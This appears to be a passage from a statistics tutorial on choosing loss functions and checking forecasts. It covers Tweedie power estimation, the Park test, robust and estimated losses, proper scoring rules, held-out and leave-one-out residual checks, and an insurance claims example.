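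### Estimating the Tweedie power

Instead of comparing a few named distributions, an analyst can treat the Tweedie power p as an unknown and estimate it by profile likelihood:

1. Choose a value of p and fit the means with the corresponding loss.
2. Estimate φ and calculate the full log-likelihood.
3. Repeat over a grid of values and take the p with the highest log-likelihood.
4. For an approximate 95% confidence interval, keep every p whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum.

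The second step is the hard one because most Tweedie densities have no simple formula. Dunn and Smyth evaluate them by summing an infinite series or by numerically inverting a transform of the distribution. When the power p is above 2, inversion works best for small outcomes and the series for large ones. The series also works poorly when p is very close to 2.

The estimated variance power for the survival times of the poisoned animals is 3.59, with an interval from 3.29 to 3.90. The model gave each of the 12 combinations of poison and treatment its own mean. The interval excludes both the gamma (power 2) and the inverse Gaussian (power 3), so the variance seems to rise with the mean faster than the inverse Gaussian loss implies.

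If the outcome is a yearly total of claims, the power has a direct interpretation. For gamma-distributed claim sizes with shape parameter γ, Delong and colleagues give

p = (γ + 2)/(γ + 1).

Exponential claim sizes have γ = 1 and so p = 1.5. Because γ determines p, an insurer with records of individual claims can estimate γ from their sizes instead of searching over p. Delong and colleagues found evidence for modelling claim counts and sizes separately, as insurers usually do, especially with neural networks, which were simpler to calibrate this way and gave more robust results. They also caution that real claims often have heavier tails than a gamma distribution allows, which is a problem whether counts and sizes are modelled separately or together.

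The profile likelihood has the same weakness as AIC. Each value of p fixes both the variance function and the shape of the distribution, so if the data do not follow a Tweedie distribution, the estimate of p is a compromise between fitting the two. When the predictions are close together, the estimate depends mostly on the shape.

### The modified Park test

Health economists use a method that estimates the variance function without assuming a shape. Manning and Mullahy recommended it in *Estimating Log Models* (2001), for choosing a loss for medical spending:

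1. Fit the means with a provisional loss, such as the gamma with a logarithmic link.
2. Square the raw residuals, y − μ.
3. Regress the logarithm of the squared residuals on the logarithm of the fitted values.
4. Read the slope as the power in V(μ): near 0 suggests squared error, near 1 the Poisson, near 2 the gamma and near 3 the inverse Gaussian.
5. Refit the means with the chosen loss.

The method works because, if the variance is proportional to μ^q, the squared residual has mean φμ^q, and the logarithm of this mean is linear in ln μ with slope q. The provisional loss does not have to be right, since all four losses estimate the mean consistently when the formula for the mean is correct. The test uses the same information as a plot of residual spread but adds a standard error.

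Taking logarithms makes the test sensitive to predictions that are almost exact. If typical residuals are about 500, the logarithm of their squares is about 12.4. A residual of 1 gives a logarithm of zero, which can pull the line down sharply. A common variant avoids this by fitting the squared residuals directly, using a gamma loss with a logarithmic link, but it is more sensitive to very large residuals.

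For this variant, the standard error of the slope in the lognormal example is about 5.8 / (√n · SD(ln μ)). With 1,000 claims, half predicted at 500 and half at 50,000, the margin of error is about ±0.16, which is small enough to distinguish a power of 2 from a power of 3. With predictions of 500 and 1,000, it is about ±1.0 and the test is inconclusive, although the inverse Gaussian's AIC is still better by 25. For an analyst who needs only the mean, the inconclusive result describes the evidence about V(μ) more accurately.

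A wrong formula for the mean can also distort the test. If the standard deviation of the outcomes is 10% of the mean and the model misses the mean by 10% at high predictions, the squared residuals there are twice as large as they should be, which makes the estimated power too high.

### Barron's adaptive loss

Engineers often choose between losses that differ in their treatment of outliers. Barron (2017), in *A General and Adaptive Robust Loss Function*, combined many of them into one formula. For an error x, with scale c and shape α, the loss is

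ρ(x) = (|α − 2|/α) × {[(x/c)²/|α − 2| + 1]^(α/2) − 1}.

Where the formula is undefined, the loss is its limit. Setting α = 2 gives half the squared error, α = 1 gives a smoothed absolute error, and α = 0 gives the loss that matches a Cauchy distribution, which has extremely heavy tails. When α is negative, the loss levels off for large errors, so distant outliers have almost no effect on the fit.

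It would be a mistake to choose α by minimising the total loss. At any given error, a smaller α never gives a larger loss, so the fit would always choose the smallest α available. Barron instead turns the loss into a density, exp(−ρ)/(cZ(α)), where the normalising constant Z(α) makes the total probability 1. The negative log-likelihood then contains an extra term, ln Z(α), which increases as α decreases from 2 to 0. With c = 1, the values are:

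| α | ln Z(α), the total for an error of 0 | Loss for an error of 5 | Total for an error of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.92 | 12.50 | 13.42 |
| 1 | 1.19 | 4.10 | 5.28 |
| 0 | 1.49 | 2.60 | 4.09 |

Moving from α = 2 to α = 0 (the Cauchy loss) lowers the negative log-likelihood by 9.3 for each error of 5 and raises it by 0.57 for each error of zero. If these are the only two sizes of error and the scale stays fixed, the Cauchy loss gives the lower total when more than about one error in 17 is a 5.

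Barron tested the method on neural networks that process images, giving each component of the image its own α. In a network that estimates depth from photographs, the average error fell from 0.398 to 0.332. Part of the improvement came from representing the images differently, since a fixed α of 2 gave 0.349 with the new representation. In a network that generates faces, the adaptive loss fitted new images much better than a normal distribution did, but only about as well as a Student-t distribution with adjustable tails.

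The likelihood approach cannot select a negative α, because Z(α) is then infinite. *Adaptive Robust Kernels for Non-Linear Least Squares Problems* (2020) avoids this by computing Z only over errors between −τ and τ. *Mind the Gap* (2022) also uses a truncated Z, choosing α by minimising N ln Z(α) plus the summed losses. But the result then depends on τ. As α goes to minus infinity, the truncated constant approaches about 8.7 for τ = 10 and 75 for τ = 100, so the choice of τ alone raises the penalty per observation, ln Z(α), from 2.2 to 4.3.

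More recently, *Outlier-Robust Nonlinear Moving Horizon Estimation using Adaptive Loss Functions* (2026) criticised Barron's loss for its unbounded range of α and its discontinuity at α = 0, and adopted a different adaptive loss. The unbounded range does make an automatic search difficult. The discontinuity is more a problem with the formula than with the loss, since the limit at zero exists and Barron uses it. For claim costs, a more important limitation is that the loss is symmetric, so it cannot represent skewness at any α.

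### Losses with no distribution behind them

Tukey's loss is a popular robust loss that becomes flat once an error exceeds a cut-off of κ standard deviations. Because exp(−loss) then levels off above zero, the area under it is infinite and it can't be normalized into a probability distribution. Tukey's loss therefore has no likelihood or AIC. Treating exp(−loss) as a likelihood would select κ = 0 for any data.

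Jewson and Rossell (2021), in *General Bayesian Loss Function Selection and the use of Improper Models*, compare such losses by their slopes. The ratio of exp(−loss) at two nearby outcomes expresses how much more likely one is than the other, and this makes sense even if the total is infinite. For each observation, they calculate the Hyvärinen score,

H = (slope of the loss)² − 2 × (curvature of the loss),

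where the slope and curvature are the first and second derivatives with respect to the outcome. A normalising constant does not depend on the outcome, so it disappears from both. The loss with the lowest expected score is the one whose slopes come closest, on average, to those of the true negative log-density. The average squared difference between the slopes is the Fisher divergence.

For squared error with a standard deviation of 1, an error of e scores e² − 2, so an error of 1 scores −1 and an error of 5 scores 23. Tukey's loss with κ = 5 scores −0.69 and 0 on the same two errors. It does slightly worse on the ordinary error but avoids the large penalty for the outlier.

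The full method averages the scores over a prior distribution for the parameters, which penalises complexity much as BIC does. Jewson and Rossell proved that, under regularity conditions, the method selects the loss closest to the data in Fisher divergence as the sample grows. After choosing the loss and its cut-off, the analyst refits the coefficients by minimising that loss.

In a simulation of 500 observations, 10% of which came from a contaminating distribution centred at 5, the method chose κ = 5, which gave a nearly optimal estimate of the centre of the uncontaminated data. Choosing between the losses was harder for normal data without outliers, because Tukey's loss becomes squared error as κ goes to infinity, so the two can fit almost equally well. With an ordinary prior, the method still chose Tukey's loss 11% of the time with 100,000 observations. With a prior that gives no weight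 to the limit where the losses coincide, it correctly chose squared error 99% of the time with 1,000 observations.

Jewson and Rossell also applied the method to two sets of gene-expression data. For 262 colon cancer patients it selected squared error, which agrees with the nearly straight Q–Q plot. For 192 patients with various cancers it selected Tukey's loss with a cut-off of 4.12, and 6 of the 16 coefficients changed considerably. An older criterion based on the same score selected squared error for both data sets, which Jewson and Rossell suggest may be due to outliers in the second.

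*A discussion of "Bayesian model selection based on proper scoring rules"* (2015) points out that the score does not apply to discrete models or to the Laplace distribution, whose density has a kink. For absolute error with scale b, ignoring the kink would give a score of 1/b² everywhere else, which keeps improving as b grows. The same discussion objects that differences in the score are hard to interpret as strength of evidence. *Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method* (2026) notes that the Fisher divergence is undefined for distributions without a density, although versions for discrete data exist.

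Jewson and Rossell warn that the score can fail to recover the relative sizes of well-separated groups, because the slopes within each group depend on the group's shape but hardly at all on how many observations it contains.

### Successors from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods address parts of this problem. *On a fast consistent selection of nested models with possibly unnormalized probability densities* (2025) uses the Fisher divergence to build an information criterion for comparing two models when one is a special case of the other. Its theory assumes that the densities fall to zero at both ends, so it does not cover Tukey's loss.

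*Robust model selection using likelihood as data* (2026) treats the log-likelihoods of each observation under the candidate models as data, and extends the approach to arbitrary losses. The approach uses the average of each loss and the covariances between the losses. The losses can still have different units, so the analyst has to put them on a common scale before comparing their averages.

Bayesian statisticians also have to choose the multiplier on a loss, which they call the learning rate. Doubling a loss leaves the best forecast unchanged but reduces the stated uncertainty. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) proposes a way to set the learning rate. It cites a 2023 comparison by Wu and Martin in which no existing method consistently resolved severe misspecification.

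### Estimating the loss itself

An analyst can also estimate a loss from the residuals without a list of candidates. Feng, Kao and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal convex M-estimation via score matching*, do this for linear regression. They restrict the search to convex losses, which curve upward or stay straight everywhere. With a convex loss, a fitting program cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the overall one. The version they used in simulations has five steps:

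1. Fit a pilot model, usually with absolute error, and calculate its residuals.
2. Smooth the residuals into an estimated density.
3. Calculate the slope of the logarithm of this density at each point.
4. Replace the slopes with the closest function that never increases, which ensures that the loss is convex.
5. Integrate the negative of this function to obtain the loss, and refit the regression with it.

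The best slope function minimises the same Hyvärinen score as before. Among convex losses, it also gives the regression coefficients the smallest variance in large samples. Feng, Kao and colleagues obtained this result for a version of the method that splits the data into three parts, uses each part for a different step, and averages the results over the rotations.

If the errors follow a Cauchy distribution, the best convex loss resembles the Huber loss. Its efficiency is 0.878, so it needs about 14% more data than maximum likelihood with the true distribution. A Huber loss with the ideal cut-off does almost exactly as well, so the main benefit of the best convex loss here is that the analyst does not have to choose a cut-off.

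The gains are larger for other distributions. The table gives the average squared error of the estimated coefficients, multiplied by 1,000, in simulations with 600 observations.

| Distribution of the errors | Estimated loss | Squared error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8.88 | 8.34 | 13.11 |
| Cauchy | 20.6 | 2,030,000 | 21.4 |
| Two normals with standard deviations of 1 and 4 | 32.0 | 72.3 | 35.0 |
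| Two narrow peaks at −1.5 and 1.5 | 0.17 | 18.5 | 320 |
| Smoothed uniform | 1.29 | 2.78 | 7.92 |
| Smoothed exponential | 2.13 | 8.65 | 8.27 |

Estimating the loss raises squared error by about 6% when the data are normal and lowers it in all the other rows. It takes about two seconds with 2,400 observations and 100 coefficients. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true coefficients 95% to 96.5% of the time.

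For the errors with two peaks, the researchers switched the pilot from absolute to squared error, because minimizing absolute error gives very imprecise estimates when few errors lie near the median. With real data, an analyst would have to notice the two peaks before making this switch.

The method assumes that the errors have the same distribution at every value of the predictors. Insurance claims violate this assumption if their scatter grows with the mean. Taking logarithms of the claims may equalise the scatter but changes the quantity being forecast. When the errors are skewed, the method estimates the effects of the predictors but not the intercept needed to forecast the mean, which a forecaster would have to estimate separately.

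### A ranking does not establish adequacy

These methods rank candidates or find the best member of a family, but they don't show whether the best one fits adequately. Suppose an analyst has 1,000 of the lognormal claims, all with the same prediction, and considers only the normal and gamma distributions. The gamma's AIC is lower by about 876, a decisive margin. But the best-fitting gamma understates the variance, and about eight claims in 1,000 will exceed its 99.9% point, instead of the one expected under the gamma. The analyst would find a better candidate by adding the lognormal, but can't tell from the two AICs that one is missing.

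The modified Park test and an estimated convex loss have the same limitation. The test returns a slope even if the variance does not follow a power of the mean, and the estimated loss is the best convex loss even if a non-convex loss would suit the errors better. In their analysis of the survival times, Dunn and Smyth therefore checked the fit separately with a normal Q–Q plot of the quantile residuals and judged the fit adequate.

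## What held-out data adds

Residuals from the training data can have the right shape even if the model has overfitted or its forecasts contain almost no information. Held-out data, which the analyst uses only to judge forecasts, can expose both problems.

### Overfitting

Training residuals shrink as leverage rises, and the shrinkage can be severe in a flexible model. Suppose a simplified regression tree sorts the training data into groups of m observations with the same true mean, and predicts each group's average. Every observation has a leverage of 1/m. If the outcomes have a variance of 1, the training residuals have a variance of 1 − 1/m, while errors on new observations have a variance of 1 + 1/m.

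| Group size m | SD of training residuals | SD of errors on new data | New outcomes inside a "95%" interval | Skewness of training residuals, exponential outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.97 | 1.02 | 94% | 1.85 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 1.10 | 89% | 1.34 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.22 | 74% | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 0% | None to measure |

The fourth column assumes normal outcomes and an interval based on the training residuals. With groups of two, a quarter of new outcomes fall outside the interval, when only one in 20 should. The Q–Q plot doesn't reveal this problem, because normal outcomes still produce normal residuals and only the slope of the plot is too low.

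Overfitting can also hide a wrong loss. Squared error corresponds to a normal distribution, which is symmetric, so it is the wrong loss for exponential outcomes, which have a skewness of 2. But when a model predicts the mean of each group of two training outcomes, the residuals in a group are plus and minus half the difference between the outcomes. They are symmetric whatever the distribution, so the analyst would see heavy tails but no skewness. A real tree chooses its groups using the outcomes, which makes the training residuals even smaller.

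With one observation per group, the model interpolates, meaning that it predicts every training outcome exactly and leaves no residuals to plot. It may still forecast well. Fissler and colleagues describe double descent, in which the error on new data rises as a model approaches interpolation and falls again as the model grows beyond that point. The training loss stays at its minimum throughout that later growth, so it cannot be used to distinguish a good interpolating model from a bad one. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) warns that neural networks and random forests may be accurate on the training data only because they have memorized its quirks.

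### Plotting held-out residuals

For boosted trees and neural networks, residual plots should use predictions for held-out observations. *Mind the Residual Gap* (2026) points out that training and held-out residuals can follow different distributions even when both samples come from the same population. The estimate of the dispersion φ should also come from held-out residuals, because estimates from training residuals are too small.

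Significance tests on residuals also need held-out data. According to *Sequential Structure-Sensitive Residual Diagnostics for PDE Inverse Problems* (2026), a paper on models of physical systems, a test of whether the residuals are pure noise is exact only on data independent of the fit. Even on such data, a failed test does not prove that the type of model is wrong, because the fitting program may have stopped at a poor solution.

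Held-out residuals do not isolate the scatter of the outcomes either, because they include the error in the prediction. In the example with groups of two, held-out errors for exponential outcomes have a skewness of 0.82, compared with zero for the training residuals and 2 for the outcomes themselves. The prediction is an average of two skewed outcomes, so subtracting it cancels part of the skewness. Held-out residuals are a good guide to the assumed distribution only when the predictions are fairly accurate.

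### Calibrated but uninformative forecasts

A forecaster can pass every check of shape while knowing very little. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, give an example in which each day has its own mean μ, drawn from a standard normal distribution. The day's outcome is normal with mean μ and variance 1. Over all days, the outcomes are therefore normal with mean 0 and variance 2.

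An ideal forecaster knows each day's mean μ and forecasts a normal distribution with that mean and variance 1. A climatological forecaster knows only the long-run record and forecasts a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2 every day. Both have normally distributed residuals. The ideal forecaster's residuals are y − μ, where y is the outcome, and have a standard deviation of 1. The climatological forecaster's residuals are y, with a standard deviation of √2, so dividing them by √2 makes them standard normal.

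The log score separates the two. It is minus the logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to the outcome, so lower is better. For a normal forecast whose variance σ² matches the variance of its errors, the expected score is

½ ln(2πσ²) + ½.

The mean negative log density is 1.419 for the ideal forecaster and 1.766 for the climatological one. The difference of 0.347 means that the ideal forecaster assigns the outcomes a density about 41% higher, on geometric average.

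Two further forecasters in the example make errors that cancel out. The "unfocused" forecaster knows μ but forecasts an equal mixture of the right distribution and a copy of it shifted by one unit, up or down at random. The other, based on an example that Hamill published in 2001, chooses at random between three wrong forecasts. One is half a unit too high, one is half a unit too low, and the third has the right centre but a variance of 1.69. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery simulated 10,000 days:

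| Forecaster | Outcomes inside the 90% interval | Average width of the interval | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 1.53 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 |

All four forecasters have nearly uniform probability integral transform (PIT) values, the probabilities that underlie quantile residuals. Every forecast from Hamill's forecaster is wrong, yet the cumulative distribution of its PIT values never differs from the uniform distribution by more than 0.0032.

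Plotting the climatological forecaster's residuals against μ would reveal a correlation of 0.71, but the analyst would need a record of μ. Without one, the climatological forecast is the best available, and the analyst cannot tell from its residuals that a competitor knows more. Comparing the average forecast distribution with the overall distribution of outcomes exposes the unfocused forecaster and Hamill's forecaster, because both make forecasts that are too spread out on average, but it does not expose the climatological forecaster.

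Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend looking for the sharpest (most concentrated) forecasts among those that are calibrated (statistically consistent with the outcomes). *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025) likewise treats uniform PIT values as necessary but not sufficient, and uses scores to assess sharpness.

The 2007 paper also has an example with real data, in which shape and skill lead to opposite conclusions. It compares 5,136 forecasts of wind speed two hours ahead at a wind energy site on the Oregon-Washington border. It scores them with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast's cumulative distribution and a step from 0 to 1 at the outcome. For a forecast of a single value, the CRPS equals the absolute error.

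| Method | PIT histogram | Width of 90% interval (m/s) | CRPS (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence (latest wind speed plus recent errors) | Flat | 7.51 | 1.20 |
| Autoregressive model | Humped | 6.55 | 1.12 |
| Regime-switching model with data from nearby towers | Flat | 5.31 | 0.97 |

The autoregressive model made better forecasts than persistence, but an analyst choosing between them by their PIT histograms would have picked persistence, because it passed the check of shape and the autoregressive model failed it.

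### A held-out comparison of losses

The same approach can decide between models fitted with different losses:

1. Fix the quantity to forecast, such as the mean.
2. Choose one scoring function that is consistent for it, so that the expected score is best when the forecaster reports that quantity.
3. Split the data into a training set, a validation set and a test set, with the test set latest in time.
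4. Fit each model with its own loss on the training set, and tune it on the validation set.
5. Score every model on the test set with the scoring function from step 2.
6. Calculate the difference in score for each observation, then the average difference and its standard error.

If each model is scored by the loss it was trained on, the scores are in different units and can't be compared directly. A shared score can still rank a useless forecast highly if it has the wrong target, as absolute error did in Gneiting's simulation of a volatile asset. For forecasts of the whole distribution, proper scoring rules, such as the log score or the CRPS, are the equivalent of consistent scoring functions. A log score on test data doesn't need AIC's penalty for extra parameters, because the model wasn't fitted to that data.

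A random split is too lenient for forecasts, because the model can learn from days just before and after the ones it has to predict. Fissler and colleagues recommend training only on data older than the test data and keeping all of a customer's records in the same set. The test set loses its value if the analyst consults it repeatedly. They give the example of 1,000 random forests that differ only in their random seed. If the forests' validation scores differ only by chance, the best will typically seem about 3.2 standard deviations better than average, but this advantage will disappear on a fresh test set.

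### Uncertainty in the difference

If the observations are independent, the standard error of the average difference between the two models is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √n. Taking the difference for each observation removes the variation that the models share because they are evaluated on the same outcomes.

The choice among consistent scores affects how much data the comparison needs. In the earlier lognormal example, half the claims have a mean of 500 and half have a mean of 50,000. Suppose one model predicts every mean correctly and another predicts 10% too high. With the gamma deviance as the score, the expected difference reaches 1.96 standard errors at about 1,500 claims. Squared error needs about 2,800 because the claims with low predictions contribute almost nothing. The gamma deviance has the right variance function for these claims, so a plot of residual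 spread can help an analyst choose a score as well as a loss.

In a time series, differences on neighbouring dates are often correlated, which makes the simple standard error too small. One remedy is to compare the models over longer blocks of time. In the wind example, the regime-switching model had a better CRPS than the autoregressive model in each of seven months. If the two models were equally good and the months independent, it would do so with probability 1 in 128.

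### When consistent scores disagree

Two scores can both be consistent for the mean and still rank the same forecasts differently. Patton (2014), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, proves that all such scores agree in expectation under three conditions:

- One forecaster has all the information that the other has, and more.
- Neither model has any estimation error.
- Both models have the right formula for the mean, given their information.

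When any of these fails, the ranking can depend on the score.

The earlier example of a wrong formula, with true means of 1 and 20, illustrates this. Fitting with squared error gave forecasts of 1.99 and 19.9, and fitting with the inverse Gaussian loss gave 1.09 and 10.9. Squared error and the inverse Gaussian deviance rank these two pairs differently because they weight the errors that each model cannot avoid differently. The first pair is better on squared error, where its average excess over a perfect forecast of the means is 0.50, against 41.3 for the second. The second pair is better on the inverse Gaussian deviance, with an average excess of 0.021 against 0.124.

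Patton illustrates estimation error with a series that depends on its last five values. One model uses all five and the other only two, and both estimate their coefficients from the latest 36 observations. The larger model does better on squared error, but the smaller one does better on other consistent scores, which weight errors more heavily at very high or very low forecasts, because it has fewer coefficients to estimate.

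Forecasters can also have different information. In another of Patton's examples, the outcome moves up or down by 1 with equal probability and falls by a further 5 in one period out of 20, plus standard normal noise. One forecaster knows the small movements in advance and the other knows the crises. The crisis forecaster has the lower average squared error, 2.00 against 2.19. A consistent score that gives more weight to errors at high forecasts can rank the other forecaster first, since the crises occur at low ones.

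The same thing happens with real forecasts of US inflation. Patton finds that professional forecasters do somewhat better than a survey of consumers under squared error, but that the ranking reverses under consistent scores that penalise errors in one direction more heavily. He concludes that whoever commissions a forecast should announce the exact scoring function in advance, not just the target. If nobody can say which errors are worse, reporting several consistent scores is still useful, because a disagreement between them that persists in a large test set implies that at least one of the three conditions fails.

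Scores for whole distributions have the same problem. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, show that common proper scores favour different kinds of error. Suppose the outcome is standard normal and the forecast has the right mean but the wrong variance:

| Forecast variance | Excess log score | Excess CRPS |
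|---|---|---|
| Twice the true variance | 0.097 | 0.020 |
| Half the true variance | 0.153 | 0.014 |

The log score ranks the forecast that is too wide above the one that is too narrow, and the CRPS does the reverse. Among the ten leading models in the Covid-19 Forecast Hub, which collects forecasts of deaths, Buchweitz and colleagues found one that ranked sixth by the log score and second by CRPS, and another that ranked fourth by the log score and eighth by CRPS.

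### An insurance example

scikit-learn's *Tweedie regression on insurance claims* compares two ways to forecast the yearly claim cost of French car insurance policies. One multiplies a Poisson forecast of the number of claims by a gamma forecast of their average size. The other is a single Tweedie model with a power of 1.9. The example scores both models with Tweedie deviances at seven powers and with squared error. The table gives a selection, with the better score for each pair in bold.

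| Score | Product, training | Tweedie, training | Product, test | Tweedie, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviance, p = 1.5 | 76.70 | **76.40** | **76.17** | 76.42 |
| Deviance, p = 1.9 | 33.88 | **33.82** | **33.85** | 33.88 |
| Deviance, p = 1.99 | 201.57 | **201.53** | **201.54** | 201.56 |
| Squared error (millions) | **32.950** | 32.955 | **32.122** | 32.131 |

At all seven powers, the Tweedie model has the lower deviance on the training data, but the product model has the lower deviance on the test data. An analyst who looked only at training deviances would have chosen the Tweedie model.

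However, the test result is weak evidence for the product model. The differences are at most about 0.3%, and the example gives no standard errors. The seven deviances all use the same forecasts and claims, so they are not independent confirmations. Only 6,237 of the 169,504 policies in the test set have a claim, and the scikit-learn documentation says the scores are likely to vary considerably between random splits. It describes the two models' performance as comparable, which is fair.

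The predicted totals are no more decisive. On the test set, the product model predicts 1.1% more than the actual total and the Tweedie model 2.0% more, although the accompanying text says both tend to underestimate. The claims vary so much that chance alone would move the actual total by roughly 4% or 5%.

The gamma model for claim size is close to a climatological forecaster, because its deviance on the test data is only 0.44% lower than that of a constant forecast. No plot of residual shape would show how small this improvement is.

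The example splits the policies at random. An insurer setting next year's prices would learn more from testing on the latest year.

### What the residuals still contribute

Held-out scores can be very noisy when the outcomes have heavy tails. A single error of 10 standard deviations adds 50 to the total log score of a normal forecast. In a test set of 100, that raises the average by 0.5, which is more than the gap between the ideal and the climatological forecaster. The CRPS is less sensitive because it grows only in proportion to a large error. A residual plot at least shows that one observation is responsible.

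Change over time can also make a past comparison irrelevant. Fissler and colleagues mention that Swiss motorways have become safer, so a model of claim frequency fitted in 2000 would do badly on data from 2015 to 2020 even if it was good when it was fitted. A poor score on recent data does not by itself show whether a model is bad or just outdated. Examining residuals in time order can help, since a drift that begins after the training period suggests that conditions have changed.

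The main advantage of residuals is that they suggest what to fix. In the wind study, the CRPS ranked the three methods but did not explain the ranking. The PIT values of the autoregressive model showed that its errors varied more at some times than at others, and allowing the variance to change improved its forecasts. Another plot showed that the forecasts gave too much probability to a wind speed of exactly zero, which almost never occurred. Changing the regime-switching model's distribution to correct this brought small but consistent gains.

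### Cross-validation for small data sets

When data are scarce, setting aside a test set removes observations needed to fit the model. In k-fold cross-validation, the analyst divides the data into k parts, usually between five and ten, and predicts each part with a model fitted to the others. Every observation then has a held-out prediction, which the analyst can use in both the average score and the residual plots. Fissler and colleagues note that the average score describes the fitting method more than any single fitted model, because a different model predicts each part. For time series, each model should be fitted only to data from before the period it predicts.

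The models fitted in k-fold cross-validation share most of their training data, so their errors are not independent and the usual standard error of a score difference is unreliable. For this reason, *The Morgan-Pitman Test of Equality of Variances* (2025) rejects k-fold residuals for its test. It proposes drawing many random samples with replacement, fitting a model to each, and testing that model on a single observation left out of its sample. The samples still come from one data set, so the errors are probably still somewhat dependent.

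Leave-one-out cross-validation is k-fold cross-validation with k = n. For linear regression it needs no refitting, because the leave-one-out residual equals the training residual divided by 1 − h, where h is the observation's leverage. At a leverage of 0.2, the leave-one-out residual is 25% larger than the training residual. *Residual-on-Residual Regression as a Tool for Effect Estimation in Observational Data* (2026) uses the same correction in its robust standard errors, multiplying each squared residual by (1 − h)⁻².

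### Leave-one-out PIT values

Leave-one-out also works for quantile residuals, with each PIT value coming from a model fitted to all the other observations. Tesso and Vehtari (2026), in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, study this check for Bayesian models, which average their forecasts over a probability distribution for the parameters. Including an outcome in the fit pulls the model's forecast towards that outcome and the PIT value towards ½. Leaving the outcome out removes this bias. Refitting n times would be slow, so in practice the software reweights parameter values drawn from the full fit.

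Leave-one-out values are still not independent. Suppose a model estimates the mean of n normal outcomes with a known variance. Each leave-one-out residual equals the training residual multiplied by n/(n − 1), so the leave-one-out residuals add up to zero, as the training residuals do. Each has the right distribution on its own if the forecast allows for uncertainty about the mean, but their PIT values spread out more evenly than independent draws would. A standard test of uniformity therefore rejects too rarely.

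Tesso and Vehtari measured this with 5,000 simulated data sets per setting. Each data set had 50 groups, and the fitted model had a level for each group and a flexible curve. Because the fitted model was correct, a test at the 5% level should reject it 5% of the time.

| Observations per group | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Anderson–Darling | New test (PIET-C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% |
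| 10 | 0.0% | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 15 | 0.1% | 5.6% | 5.2% |

The new test has three steps:

1. Convert each PIT value u into a p-value, twice the smaller of u and 1 − u.
2. Average tan((0.5 − p)π) over all the observations.
3. Compare the average with a standard Cauchy distribution, and reject at the 5% level if it is above 6.31.

The Cauchy distribution has such heavy tails that dependence between the values hardly changes the probability of a very large average.

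This construction makes the test good at detecting outcomes that are too extreme for the model, and it had much more power than its competitors when the data had heavier tails than the assumed normal distribution. But it cannot detect when the loss assumes tails that are too heavy, because extreme outcomes are then rare and the average stays too low for the test to reject. In the simulations, its power fell to zero for light-tailed data, and the other methods also did poorly. A histogram of the PIT values is therefore still useful, because forecasts that are too wide produce a hump in the middle.

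According to Tesso and Vehtari, the dependence weakens as the number of observations grows relative to the effective number of parameters. Training and leave-one-out PIT values then nearly agree, so leaving observations out adds little when a model has a few coefficients and many thousands of observations.

All these checks need an outcome that is eventually observed. *Chronos* (2026), which estimates the ages of stars from their lithium, calculates PIT values for stars left out of the fit. It treats the uniformity of these values as a test of the forecasts for temperature and lithium, which astronomers measure, but only as a check of internal consistency for age, which they cannot measure directly.
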